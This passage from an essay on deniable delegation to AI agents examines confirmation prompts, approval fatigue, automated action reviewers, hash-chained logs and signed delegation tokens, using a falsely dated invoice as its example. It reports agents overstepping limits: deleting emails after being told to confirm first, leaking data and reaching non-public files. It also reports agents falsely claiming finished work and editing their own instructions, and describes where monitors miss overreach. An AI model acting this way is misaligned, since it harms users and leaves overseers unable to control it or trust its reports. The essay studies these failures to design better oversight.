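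The result also fits poorly with other work on labels. *Investigating Dishonesty* reviews experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated more when researchers called it the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Wall Street Game". The difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other, which suggests that the name had mainly changed what each player expected of the other. In the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money, one study found an effect of framing and another found none. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports that moral labels raised cooperation in an experiment where players had reason to fear punishment by their partners. A principal instructing an agent doesn't have to guess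 a partner's next move, so this work suggests a weaker effect than Engelmann and colleagues found. Their experiment needs to be repeated before anyone bases a compliance system on it.

### What honesty oaths add

An honesty oath is a promise to be honest, made before someone has the chance to lie. The promise is general, whereas a confirmation prompt asks for approval of a particular act, but researchers have tested many more wordings of oaths than of prompts. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues gathered 98 proposals from 44 researchers and narrowed them to 20 by screening and voting. They tested these 20 oaths, a plain baseline oath and a group with no oath on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*.

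Participants played much the same tax game as in the delegation experiments, again with the tax going to the Red Cross, but reported their income themselves. The researchers measured tax compliance, the share of true income that a person reported. They randomly assigned people to take the oath either before the sorting or just before reporting, and to do so by either ticking a box or retyping the text.

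| What the oath mentioned | Tax compliance | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Honest information "in this study" (baseline) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The particular act of reporting income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| The rule that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| The money the Red Cross would lose | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| Dishonest reporting as a fraudulent way to get money | 88.2% | 22.2% |
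| Being an honest person | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Earning the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths did better than no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, after a correction for the number of comparisons. The standardised effects were small, at *d* = 0.09 (about a tenth of a standard deviation) averaged over all the oaths and 0.20 for the best one. The best of many tested wordings also tends to look better than it is, and adjusting for this reduced its gain from 8.5 points to 7.4. Even so, the proportion of people who cheated was about two-fifths lower with that oath than with none.

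These results suggest that wordings that mention the method, the rule, the harm or the moral name all work, while appeals to a person's character or to social trust do little. The four successful wordings in the table are within 1.5 points of one another, too close to rank with about a thousand people in each group. No oath beat the plain baseline after the same correction, so the evidence for any particular wording is weaker than it appears in the table. No oath mentioned a sum of money, so the megastudy offers no evidence on whether naming the amount helps.

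Retyping worked better than ticking a box for only two of the 21 oaths, but one of them was the most successful oath. Compliance with it was 92.4% among people who retyped it and 86.9% among people who ticked the box. That is a modest reason to have principals type out what they are approving. The evidence against trusting a designer's instinct about wording is stronger. Zickfeld and colleagues asked the researchers on the project to forecast the results, and the forecasts were almost unrelated to how well each oath worked (a correlation of 0.07).

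Smaller oath studies give similar results, with some caveats. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an average effect of *d* = 0.13 across several experiments, but in one of them the oath increased dishonesty, perhaps because people resented it. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, participants training for management played a game in which they could lie to another player. An oath reduced lying from 56% to 41%, although the evidence for the overall drop is weak (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test). The oath reduced lies that hurt the other player much more than lies that benefited both. A manager may tell himself that an early date only moves revenue by a week and harms nobody, so a prompt that doesn't mention the people the date misleads might do little to discourage him.

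### The claim about signing at the top

A confirmation prompt comes before the act, and a well-known paper once seemed to show that this timing matters a great deal. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed that people fill in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they sign the declaration at the top instead of the bottom, because signing first makes them think about ethics before they have a chance to lie. They ran two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 policies at a car insurer. Governments in several countries tried to apply the finding.

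*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six larger experiments, with 5,794 people in total, that found no effect. One experiment repeated the original study's first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. All five original authors took part. One of the new authors had also advised a local government that spent six months and $15,000 in labour trying to move a signature line.

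Kristal and colleagues also posted the insurance data, which other researchers then examined. In 2021 the research-methods blog Data Colada published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the mileages. Equal numbers of customers appeared to have driven 1,000 miles and 40,000 miles, nobody had driven more than 50,000, and the new odometer readings showed no sign of the rounding people do when they write down large numbers. The data did not show who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper that September, in *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021).

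Kristal and colleagues tested only the position of a signature, so their results are not evidence against honesty statements in general. Zickfeld and colleagues found that an oath worked slightly better just before the report than at the start of the study (87.4% compliance versus 85.0%), but they consider a difference that small negligible. Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, two of the retracted paper's five authors, also co-wrote the oath megastudy with many others. The megastudy's researchers preregistered the main analyses and posted the data, so outsiders can check it in the same way.

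### Three prompts for the same invoices

The invoicing agent could put the sales manager's 14 early-dated invoices to him in three ways. A generic prompt might read:

> Complete quarter-end invoicing? Approve / Cancel

The evidence gives no reason to expect this to stop anyone. It is milder than even the label "maximize profit", under which only 11% of people chose full honesty. It also leaves the manager's deniability intact and may help him, since he can point out that he followed the approval procedure.

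A numerical prompt would give the facts:

> Issue 14 invoices dated 30 September, total $212,000. The goods ship on 6 October. Revenue for the quarter will rise from $1.88 million to $2.09 million. Approve / Cancel

This prompt resembles the preview that Engelmann and colleagues tested, which also showed the true and reported figures side by side and gave the totals. On that evidence, a manager who wants the false dates will approve it about as readily as the generic version. One can argue for a small effect because the prompt includes the method, which the best oath also mentioned. But unlike this prompt, the oath asked people to promise honest reporting.

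A prompt that gives only numbers is still useful. An honest manager who wanted only the finished jobs billed would see that the agent had misunderstood him, and a dishonest one would still have his approval logged. The calculation in the first section put the dishonest manager's moral cost at $6,000 once a prompt named the invoices. If numbers alone leave it at $2,000, a logged approval still costs him $26,000 in expectation, against a gain of $10,000. Almost all of that cost comes from attribution, so the scheme would be profitable again without the log.

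A morally explicit prompt would add the people misled, the rule and the name of the act:

> These 14 invoices would carry a false date of 30 September, but the goods ship on 6 October. The company's owners and lenders would see $212,000 of revenue that it had not earned by the end of the quarter. Company policy forbids this. To use the real dates, press Enter. To go ahead, type "issue invoices with a false date".

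The evidence predicts fewer approvals here. In the slider experiment, 89% of people asked for at least some cheating under the neutral labels and 70% did under the moral ones, so about a fifth of those who would otherwise have asked for cheating chose full honesty. This is the nearest available figure for *r*, the chance that a principal drops a dishonest idea when the agent puts it to him plainly. It is rough because the experiment compared two groups who each chose once, and nobody had to back down from an instruction already given.

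The figure could be lower for the sales manager, who has $10,000 at stake and a target to meet. Explicit wording probably works best on people who were avoiding thinking about what they were asking for, because someone who has already thought about it and decided to go ahead will type the sentence.

The prompt states that the date is false without commenting on the manager. This wording follows from the oath results, in which appeals to character were among the weakest. It also makes a mistaken prompt easier to forgive.

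### Accusing honest users

An agent has to judge that a date is false before it can write "false date" in a confirmation prompt. In the slider experiment, the researchers knew which settings produced false reports because they had built the algorithm. The invoicing agent often cannot be sure, since a customer may have asked the company to hold the goods. It should decline when it is sure of fraud, so it would use the explicit prompt mostly when it might be wrong.

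The share of the agent's accusations that are wrong depends on how common the misconduct is. Suppose the company's agent prepares 200 batches of early-dated invoices in a year, of which 180 are legitimate, and that it recognises 90% of the false batches but mistakes 10% of the legitimate ones for false. It would then use the explicit prompt 36 times, and half of those prompts would accuse an honest manager, even though the agent judges 90% of batches correctly.

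Honest users would resent this, and resentment may have raised dishonesty in the one oath experiment that backfired. There is some evidence that people like AI in a moral role. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people were somewhat more willing to buy athletic shoes when an AI, rather than a human, checked that the manufacturing was ethical. But they were judging a company from outside, and a manager whose own invoices the AI questions may feel quite differently.

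A confirmation prompt can use conditional wording: "Unless the customer asked us in writing to hold these goods, a 30 September date would be false." This is accurate whether or not the manager is honest, so the agent does not have to guess his motives. An honest manager can approve it without embarrassment, while a dishonest one still has to read the word "false" and know that it applies to him. Nobody has tested such a sentence, and it may be less effective because it is conditional. Zickfeld and colleagues think that the best oaths worked by removing ambiguity, and "unless" adds some. A required field for the customer's name would remove most of that ambiguity.

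A designer could also drop the moral word and state the rule: "These invoices are dated before shipment. Company policy forbids this unless the customer asked us to hold the goods." The agent can check two dates against a written policy far more reliably than it can detect fraud. If the oath results carry over to prompts, this wording would be almost as effective, since the oath that mentioned a rule did about as well as the one that mentioned fraud. Engelmann and colleagues did not test a rule, so the only evidence for this wording comes from oaths.

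The employer could also attach the moral labels in advance to options that everyone sees. Every user who dates an invoice would choose between "date of shipment" and "earlier date (false unless the customer asked us to hold the goods)". This is closest to what Engelmann and colleagues did, because their labels described settings and appeared for honest and dishonest participants alike. Such labels don't accuse any particular user, but they may still make some honest people uncomfortable. Participants rated their own honesty lower on average under the moral labels, and the published averages do not separate honest participants from those who cheated.

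All these replies depend on the prompt's writer wanting less misconduct. A company can relabel a slider at almost no cost, whether to discourage misconduct or to encourage it. A software vendor whose customers are sales managers has a commercial reason to call the same option "optimise invoice timing", and an employer who benefits from the extra revenue may not object. An auditor judging how much a company's approvals are worth should therefore read the text that people approved and ask who wrote it.

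## Confirmation prompts: whether people read what they approve

Most of the evidence on wording comes from people who had one decision to make and nothing else to do. A sales manager whose agent prepares invoices, discounts and emails all day may see dozens of prompts, and the one that mentions a false date may arrive between two that hardly matter. Approval fatigue, the decline in people's attention as requests for approval pile up, weakens confirmation prompts as a check on deniable delegation. A prompt that the manager never reads cannot make him feel worse about the false date, and if he did read it, he can claim that he didn't.

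### What a person approves, and when

A confirmation step can show the principal a command, a plan or an outcome. For the invoicing agent, a command might be a line of code that creates one invoice with one date. A plan might be "bill the finished jobs, then date the October shipments in September". An outcome would be the batch of draft invoices, before the agent sends any. The plan is the easiest to judge, but the agent may depart from it. Few managers could interpret the command, although it is exact.

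Programmers have trouble with commands too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information; some reports fell into both groups. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

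Their remedy is to have users approve outcomes. They built a filesystem that stages an agent's changes, shows the user the net result, and makes the changes permanent only when the user agrees. With it, agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less. Staging doesn't help with acts that take effect at once, such as leaking a password, so the filesystem still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. Staging suits invoices well because a company can hold drafts for a day. However, if the manager approves 200 drafts together, he can say he overlooked the 14 with early dates, unless the summary lists those first.

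Approval can come before every action, at a few checkpoints, or once at the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. People also want more say over some acts than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The highest average, 4.65, was for sending an email to a professor. Checking a final assignment, which had higher stakes but a result the students could verify, did not provoke the same reaction. An invoice is like the email because an outsider receives it and nobody can unsend it. However, the ratings don't measure whether the students would have read the prompt.

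The software also has to enforce the confirmation step. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

The largest body of data on permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that users aren't reading the prompts. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97%, and Anthropic says that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

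Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they object when they have something they can evaluate. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

Anthropic tested whether people read what they approve by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

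The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it missed. Another 110 got past both. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue in the data, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would account for some of the drop. Fatigue within the session also cannot explain why more than four in five testers missed the command even early on.

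The 13.6% figure should be treated with caution. Anthropic was testing its own replacement for prompts and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that the automated check would probably still do better in a fairer comparison, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often a finance manager would notice a false date.

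The experiment also measured inattention, not willingness to approve misconduct. The testers gained nothing if the dangerous command ran, whereas the sales manager gets a bonus if the early-dated invoices go out and is probably watching for them. The result therefore applies mainly to honest principals, although dishonest ones can use it as an excuse.

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than these testers were. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Around three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write,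 delete or gain extra privileges. People who volunteer for a survey about permissions may take them more seriously than most, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

### Prompts that state consequences

The problem with an action can be easy to miss when the prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the sales manager's. A user has an agent reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the external auditor may receive only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all unremarkable, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

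The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated rules.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
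| User's original rule and a full log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the consequence sentence stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare that description with the user's rule.

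Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. It is uncertain whether the consequence sentence works better than the log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favor of the sentence, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, and there were only 20 people in each group. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each format.

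Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and each person saw only 12 test requests. Both conditions encourage people to pay attention. In an office where one batch in a hundred is improper, the manager learns that prompts are nearly always fine and may stop reading even the better-written ones. At the median times in the table, 50 prompts would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the consequence sentence, so a company that uses the consequence sentence would have to show about half as many prompts to keep the reading time the same.

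Clearer facts did not reduce cheating in the slider experiment, but those participants were choosing for their own profit. Hossain and colleagues asked people to enforce somebody else's rule. A sentence in the prompt stating the consequences should therefore mostly help honest managers catch an agent's mistakes.

### Standing approvals

People can reduce prompts by approving a kind of action in advance, and many approve very broadly. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

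Broad rules suit a principal who wants deniability. If the sales manager clicks "always allow" on a harmless invoice in July, his approval also covers the early-dated invoices in September, and he can truthfully say that he never saw them. A narrower rule, such as "always allow invoices dated on the day the goods ship", would not cover the early-dated ones, so the agent would have to ask about them. If he had written "always allow September dates on October shipments", he would have as little deniability as the people in the die-roll experiments who wrote their cheating down as a rule.

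People seem willing to grant narrow permissions when the prompt offers them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns each approval into a choice of scopes. When an agent tries to email a financial report, for example, the user can restrict which files it may attach and who may receive them. Sixteen people tried both this system and the usual "always allow" button. They granted scoped standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unscoped ones under the ordinary design, and 15 of them preferred the new system. The sample is small, though, and the frequency of scoped grants does not show whether people chose sensible limits.

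Yan tested whether writing rules in advance protects people, and found that it didn't. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass, or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group reviewed every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

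| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions that went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model decides what to ask about | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Participant's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 60.4% |

The rule-writers did worst, mainly because they decided so little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through did so because a participant clicked "allow" at the prompt. Participants had also judged some sample actions before the simulated day. Rule-writers were later prompted about actions they had said "never" to in 56 cases, and they approved the action in 24 of them.

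Yan could not tell why the rule-writers approved more. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The difference from the group that approved everything remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model-assisted group did not. Some of the extra approvals may not have been mistakes, because a participant could reasonably decide that a call to the airport was a good idea. People might have refused more with real money at stake.

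The second group's result matters for any design that relies on a model to pick out risky actions. The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. The participants saw only ten prompts and spent about two minutes on them in total, so approval fatigue from dozens of requests is unlikely to be the main reason. Fewer prompts give people a better chance to read each one, but the check still depends on people refusing the overreaching actions.

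### When a model reviews instead of a person

Until recently, agent products usually asked the user to approve actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that as of April 2026, 15 of 21 products did this as the agent worked, and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. They took this as evidence that experience had taught companies they needed human judgement. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

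In August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and said in an October update that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps the following week. The agreement among companies that Wang and colleagues relied on has therefore weakened, but their argument that only people can say what they want still holds.

The automated reviewer uses the user's own words to decide what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue it into approving something. The model treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. When the model blocks an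 action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

For the actions it covers, this reviewer discourages vague instructions, because a principal who wants something drastic has to name it. A clarification request has the same purpose. But the reviewer sometimes mistakes a hint for permission. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded from an earlier remark or a similar approval that the user had consented. Principals who rely on hints leave this kind of evidence.

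The reviewer also looks only for what its designers specified. The default rules cover destroying data, leaking it, weakening security, and interfering with shared systems, but not putting a false date on an invoice. An invoicing agent with the same rules might issue all 14 early-dated invoices without anyone's approval, and the only trace of the manager's wishes would be "get this quarter's number up". An employer could add a rule about dates.

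The calculation in the first section gives an idea of how good such a rule would have to be. With only a log of the vague instruction, the scheme cost the manager $2,000 in moral cost and $4,500 in expected penalties, against a gain of $10,000. If the reviewer blocks a share *b* of such attempts, he avoids the penalty and loses the gain whenever it succeeds, so the scheme pays when

(1 − *b*) × ($10,000 − $4,500) > $2,000

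This holds until *b* reaches about 64%. A reviewer that recognised early-dated invoices as reliably as Anthropic's reviewer recognised the dangerous commands in its experiment would easily be good enough, but one with no rule about dates would leave the scheme profitable. The manager faced an expected cost of $30,000, mostly from attribution, when a logged prompt named the invoices. Automated review removes that prompt, so the check depends mostly on the reviewer's rules and the wording of the original instruction.

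Anthropic's evidence from real use doesn't cover this risk. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those under automated review. Users who chose automated review may have differed from those who didn't. More importantly for deniable delegation, the figures cover harm that users did not explicitly request, so if a user hinted at misconduct and the agent obliged, the result would count as the agent's mistake.

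### Blame without control

Confirmation prompts can be unfair to a person who approves them without reading them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures despite having little control over them. By this argument, a company that sends a manager 80 prompts a day gets a record that he approved everything without giving him control over the agent.

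The criticism also undermines the prompt as a check on dishonest principals. Suppose the agent prepares early-dated invoices for 100 managers, ten of whom wanted the false dates and approve them. If the other 90 catch the problem as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, 78 of them approve as well. Only 11% of the approvals then come from managers who wanted false dates, so an approval is almost no evidence of intent. If the 90 instead approved at the 24.2% rate of people who saw the consequence sentence, there would be about 32 approvals, 31% of them from managers who wanted false dates. These rates come from different experiments with different tasks, so the example shows only that an approval becomes stronger evidence of dishonest intent as honest managers catch bad requests more reliably.

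The earlier calculation put the chance of attribution at 0.8 once the manager's approval of the named invoices was on record. If an auditor who knew how seldom people read prompts put it at 0.11, the scheme would cost the manager $9,300 and be profitable again. At 0.31, it would cost $15,300 and be unprofitable. An approval is therefore worth keeping only if the company can show that its managers had a fair chance to read the prompt.

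Observers may blame people more or less harshly than this reasoning suggests. Hossain and colleagues, Yan, and Anthropic measured what people approved, but none asked others to judge the person who gave the approval. A manager's colleagues might excuse him because everyone clicks through prompts, or they might hold him fully responsible because his name is on the approval. Until someone tests this, companies can only guess how much a logged approval deters anyone.

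One answer to unread approvals, adopted by Anthropic, is to stop asking about routine actions, where human review adds little. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That leaves users responsible for the actions where an error would do the most harm, and in Anthropic's own experiment even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. But an engineer checking a change to her own company's database has far more reason to look closely than a tester does, and she will see fewer requests.

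Wang and colleagues propose making human involvement less tiring by having software filter out the simple cases and leave the rest to human judgement. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise. They argue that designers need to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They also want stricter "liability firebreaks" for tasks that nobody can undo, such as financial trades. Yan suggests replacing prompts for reversible actions with a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and keeping prompts for irreversible ones.

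These proposals would reduce honest mistakes, but a countdown could help a dishonest principal. If the invoices go out unless the manager objects within ten seconds, he can let that happen without approving anything and later say he was in a meeting. The agent should treat his silence as a no, as it should when a clarification request goes unanswered.

An employer could also copy Anthropic's experiment to find out whether its managers read their prompts. The agent would occasionally ask for approval of something plainly wrong, such as an invoice to a customer that doesn't exist, and nothing would happen whatever the manager clicked. A manager who rejects nine of ten such tests can hardly claim later that he approves everything without looking, and one who accepts all of them should not be approving invoices. Staff might resent the tests, and a manager who knew about them might read more carefully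 for a while, but both effects would be easy to measure.

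## Instruction logs and signed authorisations

A confirmation prompt deters the sales manager mainly because somebody keeps a record of his approval. An instruction log can serve as that record only if it contains the right information and nobody can change it without detection.

### What a useful record holds

An ordinary software log might show that the invoicing system created invoice 4471 at 09:42 on 28 September and dated it 30 September. With the shipping records, that proves the date was false, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether the manager wanted a false date. To decide that, the auditor needs a record of the manager's instruction in his own words, any question the agent asked him, his answer, his approval and the action itself, with times and identities for each.

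If the log stores only "approved: yes" beside a batch number, the manager can claim that his screen asked about "quarter-end optimisations". The log should therefore keep the exact text he saw, the time it appeared and the time he answered. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a sentence stating the consequences took a median of 33 seconds to decide. An approval after two seconds suggests that the manager didn't read the text, while one after a minute makes it harder for him to claim that he didn't.

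An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that logs also record the agent's permissions when it acted, the version of the policy that allowed the action, and any human approval the policy required. It argues that a separate layer of software, not the model, should decide whether to allow an action and record the decision. It also recommends giving every agent a unique identity and a named owner, because it is hard to tell who was responsible when several agents share an account.

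The agent should not write the log either. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a handful of AI agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and command-line access. The agents could edit their own memory files and operating instructions. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted the report, for example by claiming to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. If the invoicing agent wrote the log, an auditor would be relying on the same kind of report. The invoicing system should record the action, and the software that displayed the prompt should record the approval.

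### A four-entry log

Anyone who can edit a log can edit away the evidence, so designers try to make changes visible. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a change of one character gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the code of the entry before it:

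code of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n* + code of entry *n* − 1)

The log for the sales manager's invoices might contain the entries below. The codes are invented and shortened to four characters; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character codes.

| Entry | Time, 28 September | Content | Code of previous entry | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14 | Manager: "Get this quarter's number up" | none | 7c1e |
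| 2 | 09:15 to 09:21 | Agent: "May I put a 30 September date on goods that ship on 6 October?" Manager: "Yes, if that gets us there" | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 09:40 to 09:41 | Full text of the prompt for 14 invoices, total $212,000. Manager typed "issue invoices with a false date" | b940 | 2fd3 |
| 4 | 09:42 | Invoicing system issued invoices 4471 to 4484, dated 30 September | 2fd3 | e86a |

Suppose that in October the manager gets into the database and replaces the sentence he typed in entry 3 with "approved". The code of the new text is 91b7, but entry 4 still contains 2fd3, so anyone who recomputes the codes will find the mismatch. He could then put 91b7 into entry 4, which would give that entry a new code, say 5a0c, and make the chain consistent again. This can be detected only if somebody he can't influence has kept the last code. If the software sends it to the company's outside auditor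 every evening, the auditor has e86a on file, which doesn't match the 5a0c at the end of the rewritten chain. The auditor's copy would also reveal the deletion of entry 4, because the shortened chain would end in 2fd3.

The chain reveals only that somebody changed the log, and the original text may be gone unless there is a backup. It also can't reveal an instruction that was never logged, such as one the manager gave a junior colleague by phone.

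A log is also of little use if nobody looks at it. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts two incidents from 2026. When an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute began sending data out through an anonymity network, the institute's monitoring detected it and staff contained the incident within an hour. When an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, nobody notified the agency until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Monitoring like the institute's makes an incident more likely to be discovered, whereas a log that an auditor opens only after a complaint mostly affects whether the incident can be traced to the person responsible.

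### What a principal signs when delegating

A hash chain shows whether anybody has changed the manager's words, but not whether he typed them. A colleague could have used his unlocked laptop. A digital signature ties the words to a person more closely. The signer's software computes the signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly this text. The manager can still claim that somebody stole his key, but that is a much narrower claim than denying that he sent the instruction.

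*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using digital signatures when people hand tasks to AI agents. The design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. It uses three small digital documents called tokens. The ID token identifies the user and is signed by the identity provider, such as Google. The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The delegation token, which is new, is signed by the user and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by containing their hashes, so nobody can reuse it for a different person or agent. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address for audit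 records.

The user signs an authorisation before the agent starts work. When the agent contacts a service, such as a bank, the service checks the authorisation's signature, expiry date and limits before granting access. The service can then show that a particular person authorised a particular agent to do certain things, which protects the service if that person later denies it.

The sales manager's delegation token might read "may create and send invoices, until 31 December". This is accurate but doesn't cover how invoices are dated. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources (which files, accounts and tools the agent may use) from limits on tasks (what it may do with them). They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because conventional software can enforce them exactly, whereas a plain-language instruction may mean different things in different contexts. That makes sense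 for keeping an agent out of the payroll files, but a false invoice uses the same order book and invoicing tool as an honest one, so resource limits would not prevent it. The company would still need a rule about invoice dates, such as requiring a reason for any date before shipment.

South and colleagues describe a method for turning a loose instruction into an exact rule. The user writes, for example, that the agent may work in one project's folders but not in any financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal policy that lists the folders, and the user corrects and approves it. This works somewhat like a clarification request, since the principal has to look at what his words would permit. However, South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the translation. A dishonest principal may also welcome a machine-drafted policy because he can blame the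 draft.

Courts do not always need proof of what the principal wanted. Under the law of agency, a principal can be liable for acts that an outsider reasonably believed the agent had authority to perform, even if the principal never granted that authority. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. So the sales manager's company may have to compensate a lender misled by the false invoices, whatever the manager meant. But the manager's job, and in a fraud case his freedom, may depend on whether he intended the false dates.

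Some newer proposals blur the distinction between who is responsible for an agent's actions and what its owner intended. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists an owner who denies responsibility for an agent's actions among the threats to be countered. It proposes a signed, time-limited delegation that binds the agent's actions to a human. This settles who answers for the agent, which is useful when thousands of near-identical agents trade with strangers, but it is not evidence that the owner wanted any particular act.

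### Payment mandates

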